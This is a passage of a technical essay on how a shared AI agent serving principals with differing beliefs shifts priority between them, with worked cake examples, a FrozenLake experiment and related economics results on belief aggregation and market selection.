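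Suppose the first year is dry, and neither partner changes their forecast for the second year. The first partner's share rises to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.3) = 75%, which raises the manager's probability of another dry year to 75%. The manager now expects 5.5 tonnes from millet and 4 from maize, so plants millet. Most people would call this learning from experience, and the same formula looks like a bet only when the principals want different things.

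### When the shift changes the agent's choice

Priority can shift between Alice and Bob without changing what the agent does. If Alice's updated share is s, giving her the whole cake scores 30·s, giving Bob the whole cake scores 30·(1 − s), and giving them half each scores 20. The agent therefore splits the cake whenever s is between 1/3 and 2/3. It gives Alice the whole cake only if s is above that range, and Bob the whole cake only if s is below it.

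With equal starting weights, a mild disagreement is therefore not enough:

| Alice's probability of red | Bob's probability of red | Alice's share if red | Alice's share if green | Robot's policy | Each expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 60% | 40% | Half each | 20 |
| 70% | 30% | 70% | 30% | The bet | 21 |
| 90% | 10% | 90% | 10% | The bet | 27 |

With probabilities of 60% and 40%, the bet would be worth only 18 to each of them, so both would prefer half a cake. The threshold is 2/3 because half a cake is worth two thirds as much as a whole one. If half a cake were worth only 15, half as much as a whole one, any disagreement about the colour would make them bet.

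The starting weights matter too. With the original probabilities of 90% and 10%, the robot has nine policies that do not involve chance, since it can make any of three decisions for each colour. Five of them are Pareto-optimal:

| Alice's starting weight | If red | If green | Alice expects | Bob expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.95 | All to Alice | All to Alice | 30 | 0 |
| 0.82 to 0.95 | All to Alice | Half each | 29 | 18 |
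| 0.18 to 0.82 | All to Alice | All to Bob | 27 | 27 |
| 0.05 to 0.18 | Half each | All to Bob | 18 | 29 |
| Below 0.05 | All to Bob | All to Bob | 0 | 30 |

Cutting the cake in half whatever its colour is not Pareto-optimal, so no starting weights lead to it. The exact bet remains best over a wide range of weights, so Alice and Bob could agree on it without agreeing on their exact weights.

The robot's policy changes in jumps because it has only three ways to divide the cake. If it could cut the cake anywhere, even a small shift in the weights could change the division. QuantEcon's online lecture *Heterogeneous Beliefs and Financial Markets* works through such a case, using a model from Blume and Easley's *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (2006). Two people share one unit of a good in every period, and each person's utility in a period is the logarithm of what they consume. A planner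 who maximizes a weighted sum of their expected utilities then gives each person a fraction of the good equal to their updated share of the weight. With logarithmic utility and equal starting weights, Alice would get 60% of a red cake and 40% of a green one if she had put the probability of red at 60% and the other person had put it at 40%.

### Earlier versions in economics

Critch and Russell surveyed research on social choice and on agents with several objectives, and found nothing on sequential decisions for principals with different beliefs. Critch suggested to Filan that those who study sequential decisions and those who study disagreement had not combined their subjects.

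Some economists had done so. *A Pareto-Optimal Dividend Policy* (Wilson, 1967) works out how a syndicate should pay dividends over time in a special case where the group acts like one person whose probabilities and attitude to risk combine those of its members. *The Dynamics of Efficient Asset Trading with Heterogeneous Beliefs* (Beker and Espino, 2007) studies people who start with different priors and share goods over an unlimited number of periods. The best plan depends on history, but the planner can choose it knowing only the current state, each person's current beliefs, and the ratio of the probabilities that their priors gave to past events. This is the ratio L₁(h)/L₂(h) that moves the weights in Critch's theorem.

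For a single decision, Gollier (2003), in *Who should we believe?*, multiplies each member's utility in each state by that member's weight and by their own probability of the state, then maximizes the total. In general, a group that decides this way does not behave like a person with one set of probabilities and a utility function that ignores the state. For example, we can describe the robot as an agent with a single utility function only if that function values Alice's getting the whole cake more highly when the cake is red. The robot then acts as if it cared about the colour, although neither principal does.

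The rule for updating the weights therefore predates 2017, but the theorem applies it to a wider range of problems. In Beker and Espino's model, the planner divides goods whose supply does not depend on the division. In a POMDP, the agent's actions can change the world and affect what it observes later, and the principals can care about any part of the sequence of states.

### What the theorem assumes

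The principals must have common knowledge of the agent's policy and of each other's priors, meaning that each knows them, knows that the other knows them, and so on. Critch and Russell also apply the theorem only to disagreements that remain after the principals have finished learning from each other. If Alice finds out that Bob is confident because he has already looked at the cake, she should change her mind about the colour, and they have nothing left to bet on.

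Filan asked whether rational people can disagree in this way. The game theorist Robert Aumann proved that they cannot if they start from a common prior and have common knowledge of each other's current beliefs. Critch answered that people do not share a prior, since they differ in their genes, cultures and education. Critch also doubted that people ever have full common knowledge of a disagreement. For example, two people arguing about whether a loss of privacy to AI systems will leave people distressed may not notice that they mean different things by "distressed". Different priors explain how principals can keep disagreeing, but the doubt about common knowledge is also a problem for Critch's own theorem, which assumes common knowledge.

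If one principal knows more than the other, they might trade. Critch suggests that Alice could accept a smaller weight in return for Bob's information. *New paper* (2017), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of the result, adds that it is not clear how to carry out such trades. One of Critch's ideas is for each principal to say what they would believe in response to every belief the other might hold, and then to look for a pair of beliefs in which each is the response to the other. There may be several such pairs, and the method gives no way to choose among them.

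The theorem also requires exact probabilities. When the machine learning conference NIPS (2018) reviewed the paper by Desai and colleagues, one referee pointed out that principals may be unwilling or unable to describe their beliefs precisely enough. Another noted that people are often unsure of their own probabilities, which the model does not allow for.

A referee also doubted that people would insist on Pareto optimality, since they often prefer a fair plan to a Pareto-optimal one that favours someone else. This doesn't affect the proof, but it limits what we can predict about real agreements from the theorem. Critch told Filan that the result describes what Pareto-optimal agents do and is not a recommendation, because that behaviour can lead to many bad outcomes.

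The proof also assumes that the agent can base its choice at each step on everything it has observed and done, which requires a full memory. If the robot forgot the colour before it cut the cake, it could not carry out the bet, and an even split would be the best it could do for both. The number of steps must be finite, because the proof starts at the last step and works backwards. The model also treats the agent as separate from its environment. Critch considers this inappropriate for a machine that others could copy or simulate, because they might exploit what they learn about its policy.

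Everyone in the model updates their beliefs by Bayes' rule, which can take more computation than any real person or machine can do. Critch acknowledged to Filan that people and computers also change their beliefs just by thinking, without observing anything new. The theorem gives no rule for adjusting the weights in that case. For example, if Bob works out that an argument he relied on was wrong, the agent has observed nothing that would change Bob's weight.

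Finally, in the model, the principals cannot switch the agent off, renegotiate the weights or leave once they have chosen the policy. Critch and Russell admit that real principals usually remain part of their agent's environment, and that the agreement works only if they are still willing to uphold it after the agent has settled their bets. When the robot finds a green cake, Alice knows that she will get nothing and would rather cut the cake in half, but in the model she cannot stop the robot.

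## How fast does priority shift, and how does it look to the principal who loses it?

Alice can lose the whole cake over a single observation because the robot has only one decision to make. When an agent makes many decisions, priority usually shifts more gradually. Suppose the robot divides a new cake every day, and each cake has a 60% chance of being red, independently of the others. Alice believes the chance is 70%, and Bob believes it is 40%. For now, assume neither changes their mind.

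### The rate of the shift

By the control theorem, the ratio of Alice's weight to Bob's is the starting ratio times the ratio of the probabilities their priors gave to everything the robot has observed. If the observations are independent, each red cake multiplies the ratio by 0.7/0.4 = 1.75, and each green one multiplies it by 0.3/0.6 = 0.5.

Adding logarithms is easier than multiplying factors. A red cake adds ln 1.75, or about 0.560, to the logarithm of the ratio, and a green one subtracts about 0.693. Since 60% of the cakes are red, the logarithm rises by an average of 0.6 × 0.560 − 0.4 × 0.693, or about 0.0585, per cake.

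To see what determines this rate, let q(o) be the true probability of observation o. The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how badly a set of probabilities p predicts what happens:

D(q‖p) = Σ q(o)·ln(q(o)/p(o)), summed over all possible observations.

It is zero if p equals q and positive otherwise. When we subtract Alice's divergence from Bob's, the terms containing ln q(o) cancel, which leaves

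D(q‖p_Bob) − D(q‖p_Alice) = Σ q(o)·ln(p_Alice(o)/p_Bob(o)).

The right-hand side is the average change in the logarithm of the ratio. Bob's divergence is about 0.0811 and Alice's is about 0.0226, so the difference is again 0.0585.

The table starts from equal weights. The middle columns assume that exactly 60% of the cakes so far were red.

| Cakes | Ratio of Alice's weight to Bob's | Alice's share | Chance that Bob is ahead anyway |
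|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.8 | 64% | 37% |
| 40 | 10 | 91% | 31% |
| 100 | 350 | 99.7% | 18% |
| 400 | 15 billion | Nearly 100% | 3% |

Both principals were wrong, but Alice was closer to the truth, so she eventually gets almost all the priority. Luck matters more than accuracy at first, because Bob leads whenever fewer than about 55% of the cakes have been red, which is common in short runs.

The rate also depends heavily on the principals' beliefs. If Bob had said 50%, he and Alice would both have missed the truth by ten percentage points. His divergence would then be about 0.0201, slightly lower than hers, so priority would drift towards him, but so slowly that the ratio would typically take about 280 cakes to double.

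### Why both principals expect to gain

After one cake, Alice's share is 63.6% if the cake is red and 33.3% if it is green. She expects an average share of 0.7 × 63.6% + 0.3 × 33.3%, or about 54.5%, by her own probabilities. Bob, using his, also expects about 54.5% for himself. Alice's average share under the true probabilities is 51.5%.

Such double optimism is not peculiar to these numbers. Let r be the ratio of Bob's weight to Alice's. Each observation multiplies r by p_Bob(o)/p_Alice(o), and by Alice's probabilities the average of this factor is

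Σ p_Alice(o)·p_Bob(o)/p_Alice(o) = Σ p_Bob(o) = 1.

Alice therefore expects r to stay the same on average. Her share is 1/(1 + r), which rises more when r falls than it drops when r rises by the same amount. So she expects her share to rise on average, unless she and Bob agree about the next observation. The same argument applies to Bob, and to both of them after every history.

Alice also thinks a disastrous loss is unlikely. If a quantity is never negative and its expected future value always equals its current value, the chance that it ever reaches k times its starting value is at most 1/k. So Alice thinks there is at most a 1% chance that Bob's weight relative to hers will ever grow a hundredfold, however long the robot operates. Bob is just as confident that Alice's weight won't grow a hundredfold relative to his, but it is practically certain to.

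Suppose 60 of the first 100 cakes were red, which leaves Bob with 0.3% of the weight. If he still believes that 40% of cakes are red, he thinks he has been extraordinarily unlucky. He expects the logarithm of the ratio of their weights to move in his favour by about 0.192 per cake from now on, which would bring him level with Alice after about 30 more.

### Principals who learn

Most people would change their minds after seeing 100 cakes. Suppose Alice behaves as if she had already seen ten cakes before the first one arrived, seven of them red, and Bob as if he had seen ten, four of them red. After n cakes, k of them red, Alice's probability that the next is red is (7 + k)/(10 + n), and Bob's is (4 + k)/(10 + n). They start at 70% and 40% as before, but both approach 60% if 60% of the cakes are red.

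As their forecasts converge, the weights stop changing. The ratio settles at 27/16, or about 1.7, which gives Alice 63% of the weight instead of nearly all of it. Bob now accepts that he was wrong about the cakes and, unlike the stubborn Bob, knows he will never regain the priority he lost while he was learning.

A principal who learns the truth can still lose all priority to one who learns it faster. In *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, Blume and Easley (2008) show that, under some regularity conditions, if one Bayesian has to estimate one more unknown quantity than another, the ratio of the faster learner's priority to the slower learner's grows in proportion to the square root of the number of observations. Going from 100 observations to 10,000 raises this ratio about tenfold, which is far slower than the shift between principals who never learn.

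### Observations that a principal thought impossible

Suppose a blue cake arrives, and Alice had given blue a probability of zero while Bob had given it one in a million. Alice's likelihood becomes zero, so Bob gets all the priority, even though he also predicted the blue cake very badly. Alice can't regain any priority, however well she predicts later.

If both principals gave the agent's observations a probability of zero, every action scores zero. As Critch and Russell note for a single POMDP, the rule then allows the agent to do anything. Principals who care what happens in that case should avoid assigning probabilities of exactly zero.

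Priority can also be slow to return when conditions change. Suppose the true share of red cakes falls to 40%, as Bob always predicted. He typically needs about 30 more cakes to reach equal priority if the change comes after 100 cakes, and about 305 more if it comes after 1,000.

*Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos, 2025) studies a similar weakness in investors who use Bayes' rule. Its remedy is to alter the rule slightly so that the weight on a failed hypothesis stops shrinking before the investor has ruled it out. The investor can then recover quickly if the hypothesis starts to predict well. A shared agent could protect its principals in the same way, but its policy would generally no longer be Pareto-optimal by their original beliefs. The principals would give up some of the bets they wanted to make in exchange for protection against losing nearly all their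 priority.

### An experiment on a frozen lake

Desai and colleagues built a simple agent that shows both a gradual and a sudden shift. They used FrozenLake, a standard test environment in which an agent moves north, south, east or west across a grid, and gave each principal a goal square. Principal 1 wants the agent to reach goal 1 and believes every move succeeds. Principal 2 wants it to reach goal 2 and believes each move fails with probability 0.2, sending the agent to a neighbouring square it did not choose.

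The agent's best move depends on its position and the current weights. Desai and colleagues computed a policy with point-based value iteration, which finds good actions for a sample of possible beliefs. They used a sample of 331 beliefs, then ran the policy in a world where every move succeeds.

The agent first headed for goal 2. Each successful move multiplied the ratio of principal 1's weight to principal 2's by 1/0.8 = 1.25. By frame 9 the agent had made eight successful moves, so the ratio had grown by a factor of 1.25⁸, or about 6. If the weights started equal, principal 1 would then have 86% of the total weight. At that point the agent turned and went to goal 1.

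In the other run, moves could fail, and the first one did. Principal 1 had considered failure impossible, so principal 1's weight fell to zero and the agent went to goal 2.

Desai and colleagues also examined how the agent's behaviour looks to the losing principal, who may be "tempted to end cooperation". From each position along the two routes, they simulated 100 runs in the world the loser believed in and averaged the reward. In the run where every move succeeded, principal 2 still expected a good chance of reaching goal 2 until frame 9, when the estimate began to fall sharply. In the other run, principal 1 lost hope as soon as the first move failed.

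Principal 2's long optimism was reasonable because it believed that eight successes in a row had only a 17% chance, and a single failure at any point would have given it all the weight. The principal who loses priority may therefore not expect to lose it, even when both principals know the policy and can follow the weights.

The conference reviewers of the paper by Desai and colleagues liked the theory more than the experiment. They asked for more experiments and a more significant application. The theorem covers agents that see the world only partially, but the agent in the experiment always knew its position on a small grid. One reviewer also objected to the name "negotiable reinforcement learning", because the agent computes its policy from given models and does not learn from rewards. The two runs mainly confirm that the program follows the theorem. The principals were simulated, so we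 can't infer how real ones would react to losing priority.

### Accurate traders and everyone else

There seems to be no direct successor to this experiment, but economists have studied the same dynamics for decades. In *The theory of syndicates*, Wilson (1968) asked when a group that makes one decision under uncertainty and shares the payoff acts like one person, with a single utility function and a single set of probabilities, even though its members have different beliefs and attitudes to risk. Amershi and Stoeckenius (1983) corrected his main result in *The Theory of Syndicates and Linear Sharing Rules*. When beliefs differ, linear contracts, under which each member's payment rises in a straight line with the total, are enough for a group to act this way but are not always necessary.

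Risk sharing is efficient only if, in each state, the product of a member's weight, their probability of that state, and their marginal utility of money in it is the same for every member. Otherwise two members could both gain by trading. So, other things being equal, members receive more money in the states they thought more likely.

Markets can produce the same shift without a shared agent. Suppose Alice and Bob each split $100 between two securities, one that pays out if the next cake is red and one that pays out if it is green. If they have logarithmic utility, they divide the money according to their probabilities. Alice puts $70 on red and $30 on green, while Bob puts $40 on red and $60 on green. If the cake is red, the holders of the red security divide the $200 in proportion to what they paid, so Alice gets about $127 and Bob about $73. Alice now has 1.75 times as much as Bob, the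 same factor by which a red cake changes the ratio of the robot's weights.

Blume and Easley conclude from such examples that the market behaves like a Bayesian learner. The price of the red security is the wealth-weighted average of the traders' probabilities. It starts at $110/$200 = 0.55 and in the long run approaches Alice's 0.70, although 0.55 was closer to the true probability of 0.60. An agent whose principals share a utility function would revise its forecast in the same way. Rewarding the more accurate principal can therefore make the agent less accurate if no principal has the right probability.

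If two traders are equally inaccurate, neither wins permanently. Suppose half the cakes are red, while Alice believes 60% are and Bob believes 40%. The logarithm of the ratio of their shares then follows a random walk without drift, and each trader repeatedly comes close to owning everything.

In *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, Sandroni (2000) showed that traders who predict accurately drive out the others if all of them choose their own savings and discount the future at the same rate. Blume and Easley (2006) extended the analysis to every Pareto-optimal allocation in an economy of limited size. They found that whether someone's consumption eventually shrinks to nothing depends on their beliefs and their discount factor (the value they put on utility one period from now relative to utility today), but not on their attitude to risk.

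When observations are independent, whether a trader survives depends on a score: the logarithm of their discount factor minus the divergence of their beliefs from the truth. Any trader whose score is below the highest loses their share of consumption in the long run. If Alice's discount factor is 0.90 and Bob's is 0.96, her score is −0.128 and his is −0.122, so Bob ends up with nearly everything despite his worse forecasts. Alice effectively trades later consumption for more at the start. The same could happen with a shared agent if one principal cared more about the distant future.

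Other assumptions matter too:

- Traders must be able to bet on their disagreements. In an example by Blume and Easley, two traders can buy only one asset. One trader knows that it doubles their money, and the other wrongly believes that it triples it. The optimist saves more as a result, and by the tenth period the better-informed trader has only 2.5% of their combined wealth.
- The economy must not grow or shrink too quickly, or attitudes to risk begin to affect who survives.
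- Traders must live long enough. In the model of *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies, Quasi Non-Ergodicity and Wealth Inequality* (2020), people with accurate beliefs die before they can profit from them, and those who were right in the past still determine prices.
- Preferences must add up over time in the usual way. Borovička (2013), in *Survival and long-run dynamics with heterogeneous beliefs under recursive preferences*, found that without this assumption, people with less accurate beliefs can survive or even dominate.

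An agent with a Pareto-optimal policy avoids the problem of missing bets, but a short life can matter for it too. If the robot divides only ten cakes, Bob still has a 37% chance of finishing ahead.

Easley and colleagues extended the comparison to investors who adjust to past returns without any model of the world. A Bayesian drives them out of the market if the Bayesian's prior covers finitely many hypotheses and includes the true one. If the prior misses the truth, even slightly, they drive out the Bayesian instead. A principal with a confident and nearly correct theory may therefore do well for a long time but still lose to one who keeps adjusting.

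### Will the loser stay?

Suppose the principals meet again after some history h to reconsider the agent's policy. The rest of the policy already maximizes the sum of their current expected utilities, each multiplied by its updated weight. A plan that was better for both principals by their current beliefs would give a sum higher than this maximum, so no such plan exists. The policy therefore remains Pareto-optimal as the principals learn, and they have no reason to renegotiate together, because any change that helps the principal who lost priority must hurt the one who gained it.

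The loser may still want to leave. In the single-cake example, Alice and Bob are each 90% sure of winning. Suppose that after they see the colour, but before the robot acts, the loser can leave and get utility f, where f is between 0 and 20.

To keep the loser in the agreement, the robot must offer an expected utility of at least f. It can do this by cutting the cake in half with probability f/20 and otherwise giving it all to the winner, who then expects 30 − f/2. Before seeing the cake, Alice and Bob each expect

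0.9·(30 − f/2) + 0.1·f = 27 − 0.35·f.

If f is 0, they get the full benefit of the bet. If f is 5, each expects 25.25. If f is 20, each expects 20, and they might as well agree to cut the cake in half. A better exit option lowers what both expect in advance, so both would like to give up the right to leave. Two companies might ask a court to enforce a promise not to leave, but two countries that share a powerful AI system may have no one to enforce it.

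The offer also changes how priority shifts. After a green cake, Alice has only 10% of the weight, but the robot will cut the cake in half only if she has at least a third. An agent that must keep its principals willing to participate therefore has to raise the loser's weight above what the likelihoods imply.

Whether the loser stays also depends on what he expects to happen next. The stubborn Bob thinks his luck is about to turn, so he may stay even though he has only 0.3% of the weight. The Bob who learns has much more weight, but he knows it won't recover, and he would compare it with what he could get by leaving.

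Beker and Espino (2015), in *Short-Term Momentum and Long-Term Reversal of Returns*, study asset returns in a model where people disagree about the future and cannot fully enforce their contracts.

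## Should an agent settle bets between its principals?

The full Pareto principle requires an agent to settle bets between its principals, because the agent must respect every preference they share, including those they share only because they disagree about the facts. An agent with a single prior and a single utility function cannot meet this requirement. In *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making*, Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979) considered groups that form one belief from their members' beliefs and one set of values from their members' values, then maximize expected utility. They proved that if such a procedure respects unanimous beliefs and guarantees Pareto-optimal choices, one member must dictate the group's beliefs.

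Mongin proved related results in 1995 and 1998. According to Brandl's summary of the 1995 result, the agent's preferences must match those of a single principal unless all the principals have the same prior or the same utility function.

### Why one prior cannot serve both principals

Suppose Alice thinks there is a 90% chance that the cake is red, Bob thinks there is a 10% chance, and their agent has a single prior P and a single utility function. Everyone agrees on the probabilities for coins and dice, so Harsanyi's theorem applies to options whose outcomes depend only on those. The agent's utility function is therefore w₁·u₁ + w₂·u₂ plus a constant, where u₁ and u₂ are Alice's and Bob's utility functions and the weights w₁ and w₂ are nonnegative.

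There is also a jar of olives, worth 1 to Alice and nothing to Bob. The agent can give Alice the olives if the cake is red, or it can hold a draw that gives them to her with probability 0.7. Alice prefers the first option and Bob is indifferent, so the agent must value the first option at least as much as the draw. It values the first option at w₁·P(red) and the draw at w₁·0.7. If w₁ is positive, P(red) must therefore be at least 0.7.

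The same argument works for a draw with any probability below 0.9, so P(red) must be at least 0.9. If the draw has a probability above 0.9, Alice prefers the draw, so P(red) cannot be higher than 0.9, and the agent must adopt Alice's prior exactly.

If w₂ is positive, bets for a jar of pickles that only Bob wants imply that P(red) = 0.1. P(red) cannot be both 0.9 and 0.1, so at least one weight is zero. If Bob's weight is zero, the agent ignores him and has Alice's prior and a utility function equivalent to hers.

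This is a simple case of a proof in Nakamura's *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025), which relies on pairs of outcomes that matter to only one person. The argument needs only the cake, though the olives and pickles make it easier to follow. Bob expects 20 from half a cake, and also from a draw that gives him the whole cake with probability 2/3 and Alice the whole cake otherwise. Alice expects 20 from the half but only 10 from the draw, so the choice matters only to her. The result doesn't apply to the two farm partners because they have the same utility function, so no pair of outcomes matters to just one of them. Their manager can average their priors without overruling a shared preference.

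### How little disagreement is enough

Letting people be vague about probabilities might avoid the problem. In 2016 Danan, Gajdos, Hill and Tallon studied principals and agents who each have a set of priors, and who like one option at least as much as another only if every prior in the set supports that ranking. As Nakamura describes their result, the agent's priors must all belong to the set of every principal with positive weight.

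For example, if Alice allows any probability of red from 50% to 90% and Bob allows any from 10% to 50%, the agent can serve both only by using 50%. If Bob's range stops at 49%, the agent must give one of them a weight of zero.

Nakamura shows that overlapping ranges are not enough when people find some probabilities more plausible than others. In this model, each person attaches a penalty to every probability, with zero penalty for those they find most plausible. A probability can block a preference for one option only if it makes the other option better by more than the penalty. Suppose Alice finds 60% most plausible and Bob finds 59% most plausible, while both take every other probability somewhat seriously. The agent must still ignore either Alice or Bob. The proof assumes that utilities have no upper or lower limit, so that options can differ by any amount.

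Nakamura also notes a link to betting. Rigotti, Shannon and Strzalecki found in 2008 that people with similar preferences can reach a Pareto-optimal allocation without betting only if some probability is among the most plausible for all of them. An agent can therefore serve all its principals with one set of beliefs under the same condition in which they have no reason to bet with each other.

We can respond to the impossibility by keeping the full Pareto principle and giving up the single prior, as Critch and Russell do. Their agent uses Alice's 90% when it decides about her olives and Bob's 10% when it decides about his pickles, and it settles their bet about the cake. Or we can keep the single prior and weaken the Pareto principle, but then we need a reason to overrule a preference that both principals share.

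### Agreeing for opposite reasons

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, give such a reason with the example of two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel. Each assigns a utility of 1 to winning, 0 to not fighting and −5 to losing, which is fatal. Each is at least 85% sure that he will win, so his expected utility from the duel is at least 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 5 = 0.1, and he prefers it to not fighting.

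Two gentlemen agree to a duel, though each wants to fight only if he thinks his chance of winning is above 5/6. Their actual chances add up to 1, so at least one of them is badly mistaken. If we add their utilities, the total is −4 if they fight, whoever wins, and 0 if they don't. Mongin calls this kind of agreement spurious unanimity. Both gentlemen choose the duel only because they want opposite outcomes and hold opposite beliefs about who will win.

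*Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (Nakada, Nitzan and Ui, 2025) gives a less violent example. Some voters want to approve an amendment and others want to reject it, but every voter believes that more than two thirds of the electorate agrees with them. They all therefore support requiring a two-thirds majority to pass the amendment, because each side expects to win under that rule.

Gilboa and colleagues conclude only that the gentlemen's agreement is no reason for society to approve of the duel, not that the duel should be forbidden. They therefore limit Pareto indifference to options for which all the principals agree on the probability of every outcome. An agent with one prior and one utility function meets this condition exactly when its utility function is a weighted sum of the principals' utility functions, plus a constant, and its prior is a weighted sum of their priors, with weights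 that add up to 1. The condition allows negative weights, though stronger versions rule them out.

The part about utilities restates Harsanyi's theorem. The part about priors is more surprising, since the condition concerns only probabilities that nobody disputes. To see why it holds, suppose every principal gives some event a probability of 1/2. They are then all indifferent between winning a prize if the event happens and winning it if it does not. The agent must be indifferent too, so it must also give the event a probability of 1/2.

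Next, suppose each principal thinks events E and F are equally likely, though they may disagree about what that shared probability is. A bet pays a prize if a coin lands heads and E happens, or if it lands tails and F does not happen. Everyone, including the agent, considers the coin fair and unconnected with either event. A principal who gives both events a probability of z puts the chance of winning at ½·z + ½·(1 − z) = ½. The agent must also put the chance at ½, which it can do only if it considers E and F equally likely.

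The agent's probability for an event therefore depends only on the principals' probabilities for it. Suppose a random draw selects event E with probability b and F otherwise, and a bet pays if the selected event occurs. Each person's probability of winning is then the average of their probabilities for E and F, weighted by b and 1 − b. The agent's probability must average in the same way, and since it is zero for an event that everyone considers impossible, it is a weighted sum of the principals' probabilities. Gilboa and colleagues use a more general argument instead of a random draw.

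The theorem does not determine how much each principal's belief should count. The weights on beliefs can differ from the weights on utilities, so an agent could trust Alice's forecasts more than Bob's while giving their utilities equal weight. Brandl adds conditions, including anonymity, that together require a simple average of the priors and a simple sum of the utilities when there are three or more people, with each person's utility rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

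For the cake, averaging the priors gives a 50% chance of red. If the agent gives Alice and Bob equal weight, it cuts the cake in half, because the split gives them a total of 40 and the bet gives them a total of 30 whatever the colour. It would make the same choice with any other prior.

### Telling a bet from a useful trade

The restricted principle of 2004 may be too weak, because it does not apply to options whose probabilities the principals disagree about, and many useful agreements involve such disagreement. *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2013) gives the example of Agnes, who has an idea for a company that will earn $10 million if it succeeds and lose $1 million if it fails. She thinks it has a 90% chance of success but does not want to risk her own money. Barry, who runs an investment fund, thinks the chance is only 30%. He is still willing to put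 up the $1 million in return for half the profit, since he expects to gain 0.3 × 5 − 0.7 × 1 = $0.8 million.

Agnes and Barry disagree about the probability, but both would still want the deal if they agreed, whether on 90% or on 30%. By contrast, no shared belief would make both Alice and Bob prefer the bet on the cake to half a cake each.

Gilboa and colleagues turn this difference into a test. One option no-betting Pareto dominates another if everyone it affects prefers it under their own beliefs, and would also all prefer it under some single shared belief. They prove that such a shared belief exists exactly when, for every way of weighting the people affected, the option gives a higher weighted sum of utilities in at least one state of the world. The bet on the cake fails the test because, with equal weights, splitting the cake gives a higher sum in both states.

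The test requires the agent to know only each person's utilities in each state, not their beliefs. It considers all possible weights, so no one has to decide how Alice's gains compare with Bob's. But it removes the agent's duty to prefer the bet without creating a duty to prefer the split, so an agent that has to divide the cake still needs weights or some other way to decide.

The test can also pass something that looks much like a bet. Abigail and Bart have 2 units of income each and consider a joint investment. It would leave Abigail with 3 and Bart with 0 in a state that Abigail considers certain, Abigail with 0 and Bart with 3 in a state that Bart considers certain, and each with 4 in a third state that both consider impossible. If all three states were equally likely, each would expect 7/3, which is more than 2, so the investment passes. Gilboa and colleagues defend this result by arguing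 that at least one of the two is completely wrong about the state, so both may be wrong to rule out the third. But they admit that someone could make almost any bet pass by adding a state in which it brings everyone "eternal bliss".

The economists Markus Brunnermeier, Alp Simsek and Wei Xiong avoid this problem by judging options using only the principals' own beliefs and weighted averages of them. An option is belief-neutral inefficient if, under each of these beliefs, some alternative would be better for at least one person and worse for nobody, even if the alternative differs from belief to belief. An option is belief-neutral efficient if no such alternative exists under any of these beliefs.

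In the cake example, the relevant beliefs are all the probabilities of red from 10% to 90%. At 50%, the bet is worth 15 to each person, and the split is worth 20 to each. At 90%, the bet is worth 27 to Alice and 3 to Bob. The agent could instead ignore the colour, give Alice the whole cake with probability 0.7 and otherwise cut it in half, which is still worth 27 to Alice but 6 to Bob. A similar alternative exists for every probability in the range, so the bet is belief-neutral inefficient. The split is belief-neutral efficient because no policy gives Alice and Bob a higher total.

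### Agreement that hides information

Principals may agree on a probability for incompatible reasons. Suppose a cake is equally likely to be red, green or blue. Alice learns that it is not blue, so she thinks it is equally likely to be red or green. Bob learns that it is not red, so he thinks it is equally likely to be green or blue. Both put the chance of green at 50%.

The agent now offers them an option that is worth 1 to each if the cake is not green and 0 if it is. Each expects 0.5 from it, so both prefer it to a sure 0.4. They agree on all the relevant probabilities, so a restricted Pareto principle requires the agent to choose the option. But Alice and Bob's combined information shows that the cake is green, so the option is worthless.

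Dietrich (2021) writes in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation* that Mongin and Pivato described this problem in 2020 and named it complementary ignorance. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) adds that the agent could have learned the information from the principals' beliefs. Alice assigns zero probability to blue and Bob assigns zero to red, so an agent that knows their beliefs well enough to apply the restricted principle also knows enough to combine their information.

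Suppose one principal believes the state is red or green, with 50% on each, and the other believes it is green or blue, with 50% on each. Averaging their beliefs gives 25% red, 50% green and 25% blue, which fails to combine their information. Geometric pooling does better here. With equal weights, we multiply the two probabilities of each state, take the square root, and rescale the results to add up to 1. Red and blue get zero, because each has been ruled out by one principal, and green gets 100%.

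Dietrich has a more general argument for geometric pooling, based on how a group should learn. Ideally, the agent would reach the same result whether it pools its principals' beliefs and then updates on new evidence, or waits for the principals to update and then pools. Dietrich illustrates the problem with another version of the duel, which has three possible states: the first gentleman is stronger and will win, the second is stronger and will win, or the second has a better weapon and will win. The first gentleman gives these states probabilities of 85%, 5% and 10%, and the second gives them 15%, 15% and 70%. The second gentleman is reckless and assigns a utility of 0 to losing, so the average of their utilities is 0.5 if the first wins, −2 if the second wins and, as before, 0 if they don't fight.

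Both then learn that nobody has a better weapon. The table gives the duel's score for an agent that uses the average of their utilities.

| How the agent pools beliefs | Before the news | Agent updates its pooled belief | Agent pools the updated beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | −0.75 | 0.08 | −0.19 |
| Geometric pooling | −0.74 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

An agent that averages beliefs may therefore plan to approve the duel if it gets this news, then oppose the duel when the news arrives and it averages the gentlemen's new beliefs. Under geometric pooling, updating the pooled beliefs always gives the same result as pooling the updated beliefs. Dietrich proves that, with three or more states, only geometric pooling of beliefs together with a weighted sum of utilities has this property, if we also require continuity and a minimal Pareto condition. This condition applies only when the principals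 agree about the probability of everything, so it doesn't cover the duel or complementary ignorance.

However, geometric pooling can give different answers depending on how finely we divide the states. Before the news, the first gentleman's pooled chance of winning is 50.4%. If we merge the two states in which the second gentleman wins, it becomes exactly 50%, although nobody has changed their mind about who will win. Averaging gives 50% either way. Geometric pooling also assigns a state zero probability if any principal with a positive weight does, so one mistaken principal can make the agent permanently rule out the true state.

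Yang (2024), in *(Non-)Commutative Aggregation*, argues that the order of pooling and updating should sometimes matter. Suppose one expert thinks there is a 90% chance of no disease outbreak and a 10% chance of a mild one, while another is certain of a severe outbreak. Both then learn that there is an outbreak. The first expert becomes certain that it is mild, so averaging the new beliefs gives equal chances of a mild and a severe outbreak. But the evidence also shows that the first expert predicted badly. If we average the original beliefs and then update, the chance of a mild outbreak is only 0.05/0.55, or about 9%. We cannot use geometric pooling here, because no outcome has a positive probability under both experts' original beliefs.

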